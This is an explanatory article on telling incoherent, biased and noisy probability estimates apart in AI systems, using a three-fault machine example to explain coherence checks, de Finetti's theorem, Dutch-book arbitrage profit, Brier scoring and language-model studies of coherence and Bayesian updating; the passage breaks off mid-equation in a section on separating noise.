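# Telling incoherent probability estimates from biased ones in AI systems

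## What makes probability estimates incoherent, biased or noisy?

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce these estimates when they forecast an election, diagnose a fault or rate the reliability of their own answers, and other software increasingly acts on them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes automated pipelines that flag a claim or pass a case to a human when a probability crosses a threshold.

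Probability estimates are incoherent when they contradict one another, so that no single view of the world could produce them all. They are biased when they differ systematically from what happens, which is possible even if they are coherent. Noise is the variation in a system's answers when someone repeats or rewords the same question, and it can look like incoherence or bias.

### One machine and two reports

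Suppose a machine has stopped because of exactly one of three faults: a worn bearing, a blocked filter or a loose wire. In machines of this kind, the cause is the bearing 50% of the time, the filter 30% and the wire 20%, and these are the true probabilities. Two diagnostic systems examine the machine and give different reports.

| Fault | True chance | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
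| Blocked filter | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Loose wire | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The example is artificial but close to real tests. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gives language models an inspection log for a pump that has exactly one of three faults and asks them for the probability of each fault.

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes, or more loosely anything that either happens or does not. "The bearing is worn" and "the bearing is not worn" are both events. A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, like the three faults. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, define a forecast as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event. They call a forecast coherent if some single probability distribution assigns every event its number in the list. For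 the three faults, this means the numbers must add up to 1, so Report A is coherent and Report B is not.

Coherence is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. The 0.55 for the bearing and the 0.35 for the filter are coherent together, since they leave 0.10 for the wire, but adding the 0.25 for the wire makes the set incoherent. Asking more questions can therefore reveal incoherence but can't remove it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee at the stated probabilities, and they note that this measure can't fall as they add events. Passing one check also doesn't establish coherence in general. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about the results of the 2020 US presidential election in several states.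 Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1, but it sometimes gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of the two alone, which no probability distribution allows.

Bias is a systematic gap between the stated probabilities and the true chances, or the observed frequencies when the true chances are unknown. If Report A is typical of its system, that system overstates the probability of a bearing fault by 0.20 and understates the probability of each of the other two faults by 0.10. Report B overstates all three probabilities by 0.05, so it is closer to the true chances on every fault even though it is incoherent.

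Probability estimates can be coherent and still wrong, although exactly correct ones are always coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the example of a fair coin, for which estimates of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails are coherent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

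### What evidence each fault requires

Anyone can see that Report B is incoherent before a mechanic opens the machine. They only need to know how the events are logically related, which here means knowing that exactly one fault is present. That knowledge must be correct, because a total of 1.15 would be acceptable if two faults could occur together.

Detecting bias requires outcomes, usually many of them. One machine with a worn bearing neither confirms nor refutes a probability of 0.7. Among 100 machines, about 50 will have a worn bearing, give or take 5 or so by chance. That is far enough from the 70 predicted by Report A to show that the system behind it is biased. Report B's 0.55 predicts 55, which is too close to 50 for 100 machines to show bias. Detecting that smaller gap would require outcomes from a thousand machines or more.

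Calibration also depends on outcomes. A system is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so the forecasts alone are not enough to assess it.

Asking a system the same question repeatedly reveals noise in its estimates. Zhu and Griffiths sent the same prompt to each of four language models five times and looked at the spread of the answers. If a system answers 0.55 for the bearing today and 0.47 tomorrow, with no new information about the machine, the difference is noise.

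### Coherent or not, calibrated or not

All four combinations of coherence and calibration can occur. Suppose a workshop sees thousands of these machines and receives a report on each.

A system that reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 every time is coherent and calibrated, but it is not much use because its estimates don't distinguish one machine from another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the same criticism of a model that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence. Such a model passes a calibration test perfectly, but its stated confidence carries no information about any particular question.

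A system that gives Report A for every machine is coherent but miscalibrated, because it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a fault that occurs half of the time. A system that gives Report B for every machine is also miscalibrated, and it is incoherent, but its errors are smaller.

A system can also be incoherent but calibrated. Suppose half of the machines are old and half are new. The true chances for bearing, filter and wire are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in old machines and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in new ones, so the averages are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that the system takes age into account when asked about the bearing but ignores it when asked about the wire. It reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for an old machine, a total of 1.1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for a new one, a total of 0.9. Every report is incoherent, but the system is calibrated because the bearing is worn in 60% of the machines where it states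 0.6 and in 40% of those where it states 0.4, the filter is blocked in 30% of all machines, and the wire is loose in 20%.

The 0.2 estimate for the wire is wrong in opposite directions for old and new machines, so the errors cancel when the workshop pools the two groups. Matta and colleagues stress that a system calibrated on one population can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it.

The totals of 1.1 and 0.9 average out to 1. Each machine has exactly one fault, so calibrated probabilities for the three possible faults must add up to 1 on average across all machines. If a system consistently gave a total of 1.15, the workshop could tell without inspecting any machines that the system was not calibrated on all three questions, but it could not tell which of the three answers was too high.

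Li and colleagues found incoherent estimates in Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers typed questions with probabilities instead of text. They tested it on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied, and asked about the labels one at a time. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

### Where a total of 1.15 can come from

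"Incoherent" describes the numbers in Report B and leaves their cause open. There are at least four candidates, and they call for different remedies.

The system may really contradict itself. Perhaps it relies on the machine's running hours when asked about the bearing, and on the maintenance log when asked about the filter or the wire. The probabilities for the bearing, filter and wire might be 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 based on the running hours, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 based on the log. Each set adds up to 1, but Report B takes its bearing figure from the first set and the other two from the second.

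A distortion shared by all the answers gives the same result. If the system's underlying estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and its way of producing answers adds 0.05 to each, the result is exactly Report B, even though its beliefs about the machine are consistent with each other. In the extreme case, a system answers 0.5 to every question, and its three estimates total 1.5. Zhu and Griffiths observe that such constant answers would break the rules of probability in much the same pattern as human judgments do.

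Noise could also explain a total above 1. The three answers may all have happened to come out high, and repeating the request might give 0.48, 0.27 and 0.20, which add up to 0.95. Noise doesn't explain Jev's totals, because its answers to identical requests differed by only 0.012 on average, and random variation would be unlikely to push the total above 1 on nearly every item.

Finally, someone may have added the excess on purpose. A bookmaker makes a profit by setting odds whose implied probabilities sum to more than 1, and an engineer might raise every fault probability a little so that nobody overlooks a fault. If the excess in Report B is a deliberate margin like these, the report is working as its designer intended. We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from one report.

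### Scoring a forecast

Outside invented examples, the true chances are unknown, so forecasters compare their probabilities with outcomes. The best-known method is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). The score is the sum, over all events, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Many authors average the squared differences instead of adding them.

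If the bearing turns out to be worn, Report A scores

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.14,

and Report B scores 0.3875. Report A does better on this machine because it put more on the fault that was there. With a blocked filter the scores are 1.14 for A and 0.7875 for B, and with a loose wire 1.34 and 0.9875. Weighting the three cases by their true chances gives an expected score of 0.68 for Report A, about 0.63 for Report B and 0.62 for the true chances themselves. So Report A wins on half of the machines and loses in the long run. The 0.62 is the uncertainty that remains for anyone who knows only how common each fault is.

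The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by stating its real probability. Predd and colleagues check this for someone who believes that an event has probability 0.6. Stating 0.6 gives an expected score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

Stating 0.65 instead gives 0.2425, which is worse. If the rule used the plain gap in place of its square, the honest answer would expect 0.48 and the exaggerated one 0.47, so exaggeration would pay. A rule like that measures a forecaster's tactics along with its estimates. (Gneiting and Raftery reserve the words "strictly proper" for rules under which honesty is the only best answer, and also count as proper those under which it merely ties.)

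Measured by squared gaps, a step from 0.01 to 0.02 is tiny, although it doubles the stated chance. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), stretch the scale near 0 and 1. The log-odds of 0.01 are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 and those of 0.02 are −3.89, a difference of about 0.7. Going from 0.33 to 0.50 is also a change of about 0.7, a comparison Potash uses to explain the scale. In log-odds, Report B's two errors of 0.05 become 0.20 for the bearing and 0.29 for the wire. Two studies can therefore disagree about which error is larger only because they use different scales.

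### Reading a probability out of a language model

It is not obvious which number is a language model's probability estimate, because there is more than one readout, or method of obtaining a probability from the model. Three are common. The model can write the probability as a number, such as "0.55". A researcher can use the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words or word fragments of an answer such as "yes". Or the researcher can ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree.

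These numbers can differ. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that even a single readout can give different results for the same answer, because the token probability depends on the text before it. A claim that a model is incoherent or biased is therefore a claim about the model and the readout together.

### Why the difference matters in use

A stable bias can be corrected. If, in the workshop's records, the bearing was worn in half of the machines to which the system gave 0.7, the mechanic can read later estimates of 0.7 as 0.5. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.8 or more, it rained only half of the time. He advised adjusting the scale. The forecasts were still informative, because it rained more often when the stated probability was higher.

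An incoherent set of probabilities creates an earlier problem, because it can imply more than one estimate for the same event. Suppose the mechanic replaces the bearing whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. When asked directly about the bearing, the system behind Report B gives 0.55, so the mechanic replaces it. When asked about the filter and the wire, the system gives 0.35 and 0.25, which leaves 0.40 for the bearing, so the mechanic doesn't replace it. Li and colleagues measured a discrepancy of this kind in Jev, whose probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question. They advise against mixing question forms in one decision rule.

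Past outcomes can still help if the incoherence is regular. If the system added 0.05 to every answer on every machine, the error would also show up in the workshop's records, and subtracting 0.05 would correct both the bias and the total. Potash's results for seven language models suggest that incoherence is not usually this regular. The inconsistencies that survived rewording differed mostly from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Coherence can also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar asked an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for the probabilities of 14 related events in a stock's next-day return. Its answers were measurably incoherent when they asked each question in a separate session, but almost perfectly coherent when they asked all 14 in the same session.

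## How can coherence be tested before any outcome is known?

A coherence test requires only a system's answers and the logical relations among the events, so it works as well for an event ten years away as for one tomorrow. Those relations give equations and inequalities that every coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. The equations are called identities, and a residual is the difference between the two sides of an identity when the system's answers are substituted into it.

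### The basic checks

In the mid-19th century, the English mathematician George Boole asked which numbers could be the frequencies of logically connected events. He called the resulting rules "conditions of possible experience", a phrase Abramsky (2020) uses in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*. The table lists the rules that testers use most.

The examples use the machine with one of three faults. Half of the machines are old, and the bearing is worn in 60% of old machines and 40% of new ones. "P(A given B)" is a conditional probability, the probability of A supposing B is true.

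| Check | Rule | Example with the true chances |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Bearing worn or not worn: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Partition | The probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1 | Three faults: 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Implication | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | A worn bearing implies a clear filter: 0.5 ≤ 0.7 |
| Conjunction bounds | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and 0 | Worn bearing and old machine: 0 ≤ 0.3 ≤ 0.5 |
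| Disjunction bounds | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) and 1 | Worn bearing or old machine: 0.5 ≤ 0.7 ≤ 1 |
| Sum rule | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.7 |
| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) | Worn bearing and old machine: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Worn bearing: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

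Report B's probabilities total 1.15, so it fails the partition check with a residual of 0.15. GPT-5 broke a conjunction bound in its answers about the 2020 US election.

The bounds are easier to satisfy than the equations because they allow a range of answers. Suppose a system gives 0.1 for "the machine is old and its bearing is worn" and gets everything else in the table right. This is within the conjunction bounds of 0 and 0.5, but it fails the product rule, which requires 0.3.

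### Answers that pass each check and still conflict

Checking the conjunction bounds is enough to test whether probability estimates for two events and their conjunction are coherent. *Boole-Bell-type inequalities in Mathematica* illustrates this with an urn in which some balls are yellow, some are wooden and some are both. If the three stated proportions satisfy the bounds, someone could fill an urn to match them.

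Probability estimates for three events can be incoherent even when the estimates for each pair of events are coherent. Suppose a workshop repairs machines that can have any number of three faults, including none. A system gives each fault a probability of 0.5 and gives any two faults a probability of 0 of occurring together. Its answers about any two faults are coherent, since they would be right if every machine had exactly one of those two faults and each occurred half of the time. But if no two faults ever occur together, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.5.

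*Bell's inequality* (2007) describes the general problem, which Boole had already posed. The probabilities for every pair of three variables can be well defined even when no joint distribution for all three exists. Abramsky calls such data "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent".

Abramsky also derives a check that catches many of these cases. If m statements can't all be true, at least one is false whatever happens, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and their probabilities of being true add up to at most m − 1. In the second workshop, the statements "exactly one of bearing and filter is faulty", "exactly one of filter and wire is faulty" and "exactly one of bearing and wire is faulty" can't all be true, because at least two of the three parts must be in the same state, faulty or not. Their probabilities can therefore total at most 2, but the system's answers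 imply a probability of 1 for each and a total of 3.

A single test that covers all inequalities like this one is better than adding them one at a time, because the list grows quickly with the number of events.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied such a test in the 20th century. It starts from the possible truth assignments, which are lists with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that does not. For the machine with exactly one fault there are three:

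- worn bearing: (1, 0, 0)
- blocked filter: (0, 1, 0)
- loose wire: (0, 0, 1)

A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible truth assignments, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Report A is such an average, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No weights produce Report B, because the values in each assignment add up to 1, so the values in any weighted average of them do too, and Report B's probabilities don't.

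Predd and colleagues give a short proof. If a probability distribution lies behind the answers, the probability of each event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in which it happens. That sum is an average of ones, for the outcomes in which the event happens, and zeros, for the rest, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Conversely, if a single set of weights produces all the answers as averages of this kind, those weights are a probability distribution over the outcomes that gives the same answers.

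The three probabilities in a report can be plotted as a point in space. The three truth assignments are also points, and the coherent reports fill the flat triangle between them. Report A lies on the triangle and Report B lies slightly off it. Two events and their conjunction have four truth assignments, (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the coherent reports fill a pyramid with four triangular faces, one for each conjunction bound. In both cases, the shape is called the convex hull of the truth assignments.

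De Finetti also described coherence in terms of bets. In this account, a system that gives a probability of 0.55 to the bearing being worn would either buy or sell, at a price of 0.55, a contract that pays 1 if the bearing is worn and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the system loses money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

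Geometry explains both directions, as the blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) shows. If the answers are coherent, every bet has an average profit of zero under the distribution behind them, so no combination can win in every outcome. If they are incoherent, there is a nearest coherent set, and a bettor can stake on each event in proportion to the gap between the two. For Report B the nearest coherent set is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. All three gaps are 0.05, so the bettor should bet equally against each fault. (These are also the true chances, but only because of how the example is built. A coherence test has no access to the true chances.)

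Philosophers dispute whether a Dutch book makes incoherence irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and might even be offered the same bets with the sides reversed, which would guarantee them a gain. These objections matter less when the bets are used only to measure coherence. A more relevant objection is that some logical relations are hard to see. A system that can't tell whether a very large number is prime may reasonably answer 0.5, although the strict theory allows only 0 or 1 because the number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not. Coherence tests are fairer when the relations between events are obvious, like those between the three faults.

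### Measuring incoherence by the guaranteed profit

De Finetti's theorem separates coherent sets of probability estimates from incoherent ones. Andrews and Sarkar measure how incoherent a set is by computing its arbitrage profit, the largest gain that a Dutch book can guarantee per unit staked.

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy the contract and negative to sell it. In outcome j the bet on event i gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), so the arbitrage profit is

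maximum over stakes b of [ minimum over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner part is the worst result a given set of bets can have. The outer part picks the bets whose worst result is best. The limit on the stakes keeps the profit finite. The whole problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

For Report B, the bettor sells one third of a contract on each fault. The sales bring in (0.55 + 0.35 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.383. Exactly one fault is present, so the bettor pays out one third, about 0.333, whichever fault it is, and is guaranteed a profit of 0.05.

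No other bets do better, which follows from a second way of calculating the same number, known as the dual of the linear program:

minimum over coherent sets q of [ maximum over events i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ].

The arbitrage profit is the smallest number x for which the whole set of answers can be made coherent without changing any answer by more than x. Suppose the answers can be made coherent with no change larger than 0.05. Under the corrected probabilities, a bettor who stakes 1 in total has an expected profit of at most 0.05, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit. Subtracting 0.05 from each answer makes Report B coherent, so 0.05 is the most a bettor can guarantee.

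On this second reading, a profit of 0.002 means that changes of at most 0.2 percentage points would make the set coherent, and a profit of 0.2 means that at least one answer has to move by 20 points. For a partition, the profit is usually the residual divided by the number of outcomes. For example, a total of 1.15 leaves a residual of 0.15, which gives a profit of 0.05 with three outcomes and 0.075 with two.

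The calculation requires a list of all possible outcomes, which can be too long to be practical. Ten unrelated yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes the general problem as a linear program of exponential size. Abramsky cites a proof by Itamar Pitowsky that deciding coherence is NP-complete even when the questions concern only single events and pairs of events. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Testers can avoid the difficulty by choosing sets of events with few possible combinations.

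### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested language models on stock returns, because contracts on such events are common in prediction markets. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave them 100 "stock-days". They gave each model the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked it to estimate probabilities for the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Four ranges form 14 events, such as "a large fall or a large rise", excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

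In the basic test, every question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked. The models had to give probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. Across 15 models and several variants of the test, Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers.

In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for "a small fall or a small rise". The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. If each probability is the price of a contract that pays 1 when the event happens, buying one third of each of the first two contracts and selling one third of the last guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

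The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the most coherent model's estimates allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6 of them. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Among the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models, the two models differed measurably in profit in 101 pairs but in Brier score in only 32.

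The Brier scores probably fall in a narrow range because daily returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who knew only that returns follow a bell curve with the given spread would expect a score of about 0.205, and greater skill could improve on that only slightly. In contrast, any model could in principle reach a profit of zero.

The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). More coherent models therefore tended to be more accurate, although this doesn't establish that coherence made them so. Some models' training data extend past the test dates, so they may have seen the actual returns, which could improve their Brier scores.

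**Linked events.** Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once, including joint events such as "both fall sharply". Adding the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024, but some increase was likely because extra events can never lower the profit. They therefore compared sets of equal size, each with four single events and four joint events. In the linked sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out and didn't have to satisfy this equation. Profits were 0.001 higher in the linked sets for two stocks, and a similar comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.002. Because the linked sets contain one more equation to violate, the result is best read as evidence that the model's joint and single estimates don't match.

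In another variant, the question came with an irrelevant personal note from the user. Most of the seven notes made the answers less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. The largest effects came from a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from an expression of optimism, but mentioning a phone battery at 70% or having had coffee also had an effect. Useful information had mixed effects. A summary of how often past returns fell in each range reduced the profit, while a recent headline about the company and instructions for a forecasting procedure each increased it.

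**Questions asked together.** The profit fell almost to rounding error when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one session. Asking about an event and its opposite together also made the answers more coherent, but pairing less closely related events made them less coherent. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the model seeing a closely related question, not just any second question. A model that sees all 14 events can use arithmetic to make its answers add up, so the joint test measures whether it can produce a coherent set on request, while separate sessions measure whether its answers to different users fit together.

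Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These profits measure the forecasts' incoherence before anyone can score the forecasts for accuracy.

### Coherence when new evidence arrives

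The tests so far compare answers that a system gives on the same information. Probability theory also constrains how those answers should change with new evidence. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.5 to a worn bearing and 0.3 to a blocked filter, so the odds between them are 5 to 3. It also estimates that a machine squeals 60% of the time with a worn bearing and 20% of the time with a blocked filter, which makes a squeal three times as likely with a worn bearing. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, requires the system to multiply the odds by 3 when it learns of a squeal, which makes them 5 to 1.

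If the system moves only to 3 to 1, its answers before and after the squeal are incoherent. Its log-odds move in the right direction, but by only 0.59, about half the change of ln 3, or 1.10, implied by its own estimates.

Bad updating can also produce a Dutch book, with some of the bets placed after the evidence arrives. Suppose the system now gives the bearing 0.5 but will give it 0.7 after a squeal and 0.6 after silence. A bettor can buy the contract today for 0.5 and sell it back tomorrow for at least 0.6. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through three wagers in which someone who updates badly loses two cents in every case. A system avoids such losses only if its present probability is a weighted average of the probabilities it will state after each possible piece of evidence. A coherent system therefore can't expect its own estimate to rise. Mathematicians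 call this the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated it on synthetic data.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating on a larger scale. They built short texts in ten categories. In the category of novelists, the text might name Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author, and the evidence might be that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". From the token probabilities, they calculated three things for each pair of authors:

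- how likely the model found one author relative to the other before the evidence
- the same ratio after the evidence
- how likely the model found the evidence itself, given each author

The last of these determines how far the log-odds should move, and the first two show how far they did move. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and actual movements over all 6,460 cases. A model that updated perfectly would score 1. The test doesn't require knowing anyone's actual favourite author, because it compares the model's estimates only with each other.

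All the models had positive coefficients. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.48 and the largest Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.74. Larger models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. But even the largest Qwen model moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the cases.

A correlation does not measure the size of the steps. A model that always moved its estimates one tenth of the required distance would have a perfect coefficient, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope of the relation, which should be 1. It was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the models they list, so the estimates moved too little. Imran and colleagues could not explain this. One clue is that the slope was lower for less likely pieces of evidence, and the evidence texts were much less likely than the names. Random error in the required movements would also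 flatten the slope, so the models' movements may be closer to the required size than the slope suggests.

The alternative measure, the average squared gap between required and actual movements, has a worse flaw. A model that gives every word the same probability has an error of zero, because its required and actual movements are both zero. Imran and colleagues chose the correlation for this reason. They suspect that an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because it used an error-based measure.

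Imran and colleagues tested only models with at most about 15 billion parameters and no training as assistants, so the results may not carry over to current systems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to language models playing strategic games and found that their updating became less consistent with Bayes' theorem as the games went on.

### The case for tests without outcomes

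Most evaluations of AI systems need labels, which are correct answers supplied by people or events. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that theorems like de Finetti's make a useful class of tests possible without labels. These theorems show that answers based on a single probability distribution avoid Dutch books, and that any answers that avoid Dutch books could have come from such a distribution. The second result makes the test complete, meaning that once a set of answers passes, no further check of the same answers can reveal incoherence. Checking a few chosen probability identities, as Paleka and colleagues did in earlier work on forecasting, doesn't give that assurance.

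Testers can also generate any number of questions by computer, with logical relations that they know in advance. Andrews recommends giving the system one role throughout, such as weather forecaster, because answers in different roles need not agree. Testers can still reword the questions, and contradictory answers to different wordings count as incoherence. The same approach extends to choices. A theorem by Sydney Afriat can be used to test whether purchases at different prices are all consistent with a single set of preferences, and another theorem can be used to test beliefs and preferences together. Andrews found no application of the second theorem to language models.

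The guarantee covers only the answers the tester collected. Two systems can therefore be compared only on the same set of events, and a low profit on 14 events does not imply a low profit on a richer set.

The logical relations must also hold. If a machine turned out to have two faults, the bettor who sold one third of a contract on each would take in 0.383 and pay out 0.667, so the supposedly guaranteed profit would become a loss of about 0.28. The answers must also refer to the same situation and rest on the same information. Abramsky discusses a quantum experiment in which four statements that can't all be true have frequencies of 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3.25, above the limit of 3. The frequencies are correct, but each comes from a different measurement arrangement, and no single arrangement yields all four. Similarly, an AI system that is told a machine's age in one question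 but not in another can have good reason to give conflicting answers.

Andrews stresses that a coherent system can hold any beliefs, so dogmatic and uninformative forecasters can both pass a coherence test. In the stock test, a forecaster that gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 every day, and added these to get the probabilities of the other events, would have an arbitrage profit of zero. If returns followed a bell curve, its expected Brier score would be about 0.214, close to that of the worst of the 15 models.

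## Is an inconsistency persistent or only random variation?

Many language models give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice. A model whose answers vary around coherent values will still violate almost every probability identity by some amount, so a single failed check is weak evidence that its underlying estimates are incoherent.

### How large a miss noise can produce

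In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a forecasting system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket five times each. Its probabilities for the same question had an average standard deviation of about 0.04. Suppose a diagnostic system's estimates for three diagnoses vary independently by that much around the true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their total then has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √3, or about 0.07, and differs from 1 by about 0.055 on average.

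A system that gives a total of exactly 1.055 every time has the same average miss. Averaging the absolute misses discards their signs, so it can't distinguish the two systems. Keeping the signs and averaging over many machines doesn't help either, because a system whose totals are always too high on some machines and always too low on others would also average zero. To tell persistent misses from random ones, the tester has to repeat the questions about the same machine.

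Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, calculated how large a gap noise alone would produce. They wanted to know whether a model changes its probability for an event when the prompt mentions payoffs, so they compared one answer given with payoffs to the average of five given without them. Even if the payoffs have no effect, the expected absolute gap is

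√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single answers with and without payoffs. If both are 0.04, this noise floor is 0.035. Yamin and colleagues remove it by subtracting squares, because independent sources of variation add up in squares. A measured gap of 0.05 then leaves √(0.05² − 0.035²), or about 0.036, whereas plain subtraction would leave 0.015. Li and colleagues estimated a similar floor for Jev, whose violations were about five times as large.

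Another approach is to assume the same amount of noise for every system. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, argue that an election model can give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next without being worthless. One of their tests allows for as much noise as a forecaster would have if it simulated each event 400 times and counted how often it happened. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.59 for its opposite just pass. But a system that gives exactly those two answers every time also passes, although noise doesn't cause its incoherence. Paleka and colleagues left measuring each forecaster's actual noise to future work.

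### Potash's test

Potash measures that noise by asking the same questions in several wordings. It tests the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), where z ranges over the possible causes or conditions. The prompt never states which z is true, so the model must infer it from records such as an inspection log.

Suppose a model gives the three faults probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It also estimates that the machine will break down again within 30 days with probability 0.8 if the bearing is worn, 0.4 if the filter is blocked and 0.2 if the wire is loose. Together these answers imply a breakdown probability of

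0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56.

If the model answers 0.65 when asked directly, the residual in log-odds is ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.56/0.44), or about +0.38. A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the probability implied by the parts. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

This example takes seven questions: one about the breakdown, three about the faults and three about the breakdown given each fault. Potash sends every question in a separate call, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

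Other items concern news sources with records of past accuracy, or claims that combine several linked statements. Potash built the claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, and replaced the real names with invented ones so models could not answer from memory. Some items state every number, while others use words such as "usually". Potash generated all the items from known probabilities and so can also measure accuracy. The selection excludes items where the cause makes little difference to the event, because a model could pass those by repeating one number.

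### Separating the noise from the rest

Potash asked 60 items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Let rᵢₖ be the residual of item i in wording k. The analysis assumes that

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

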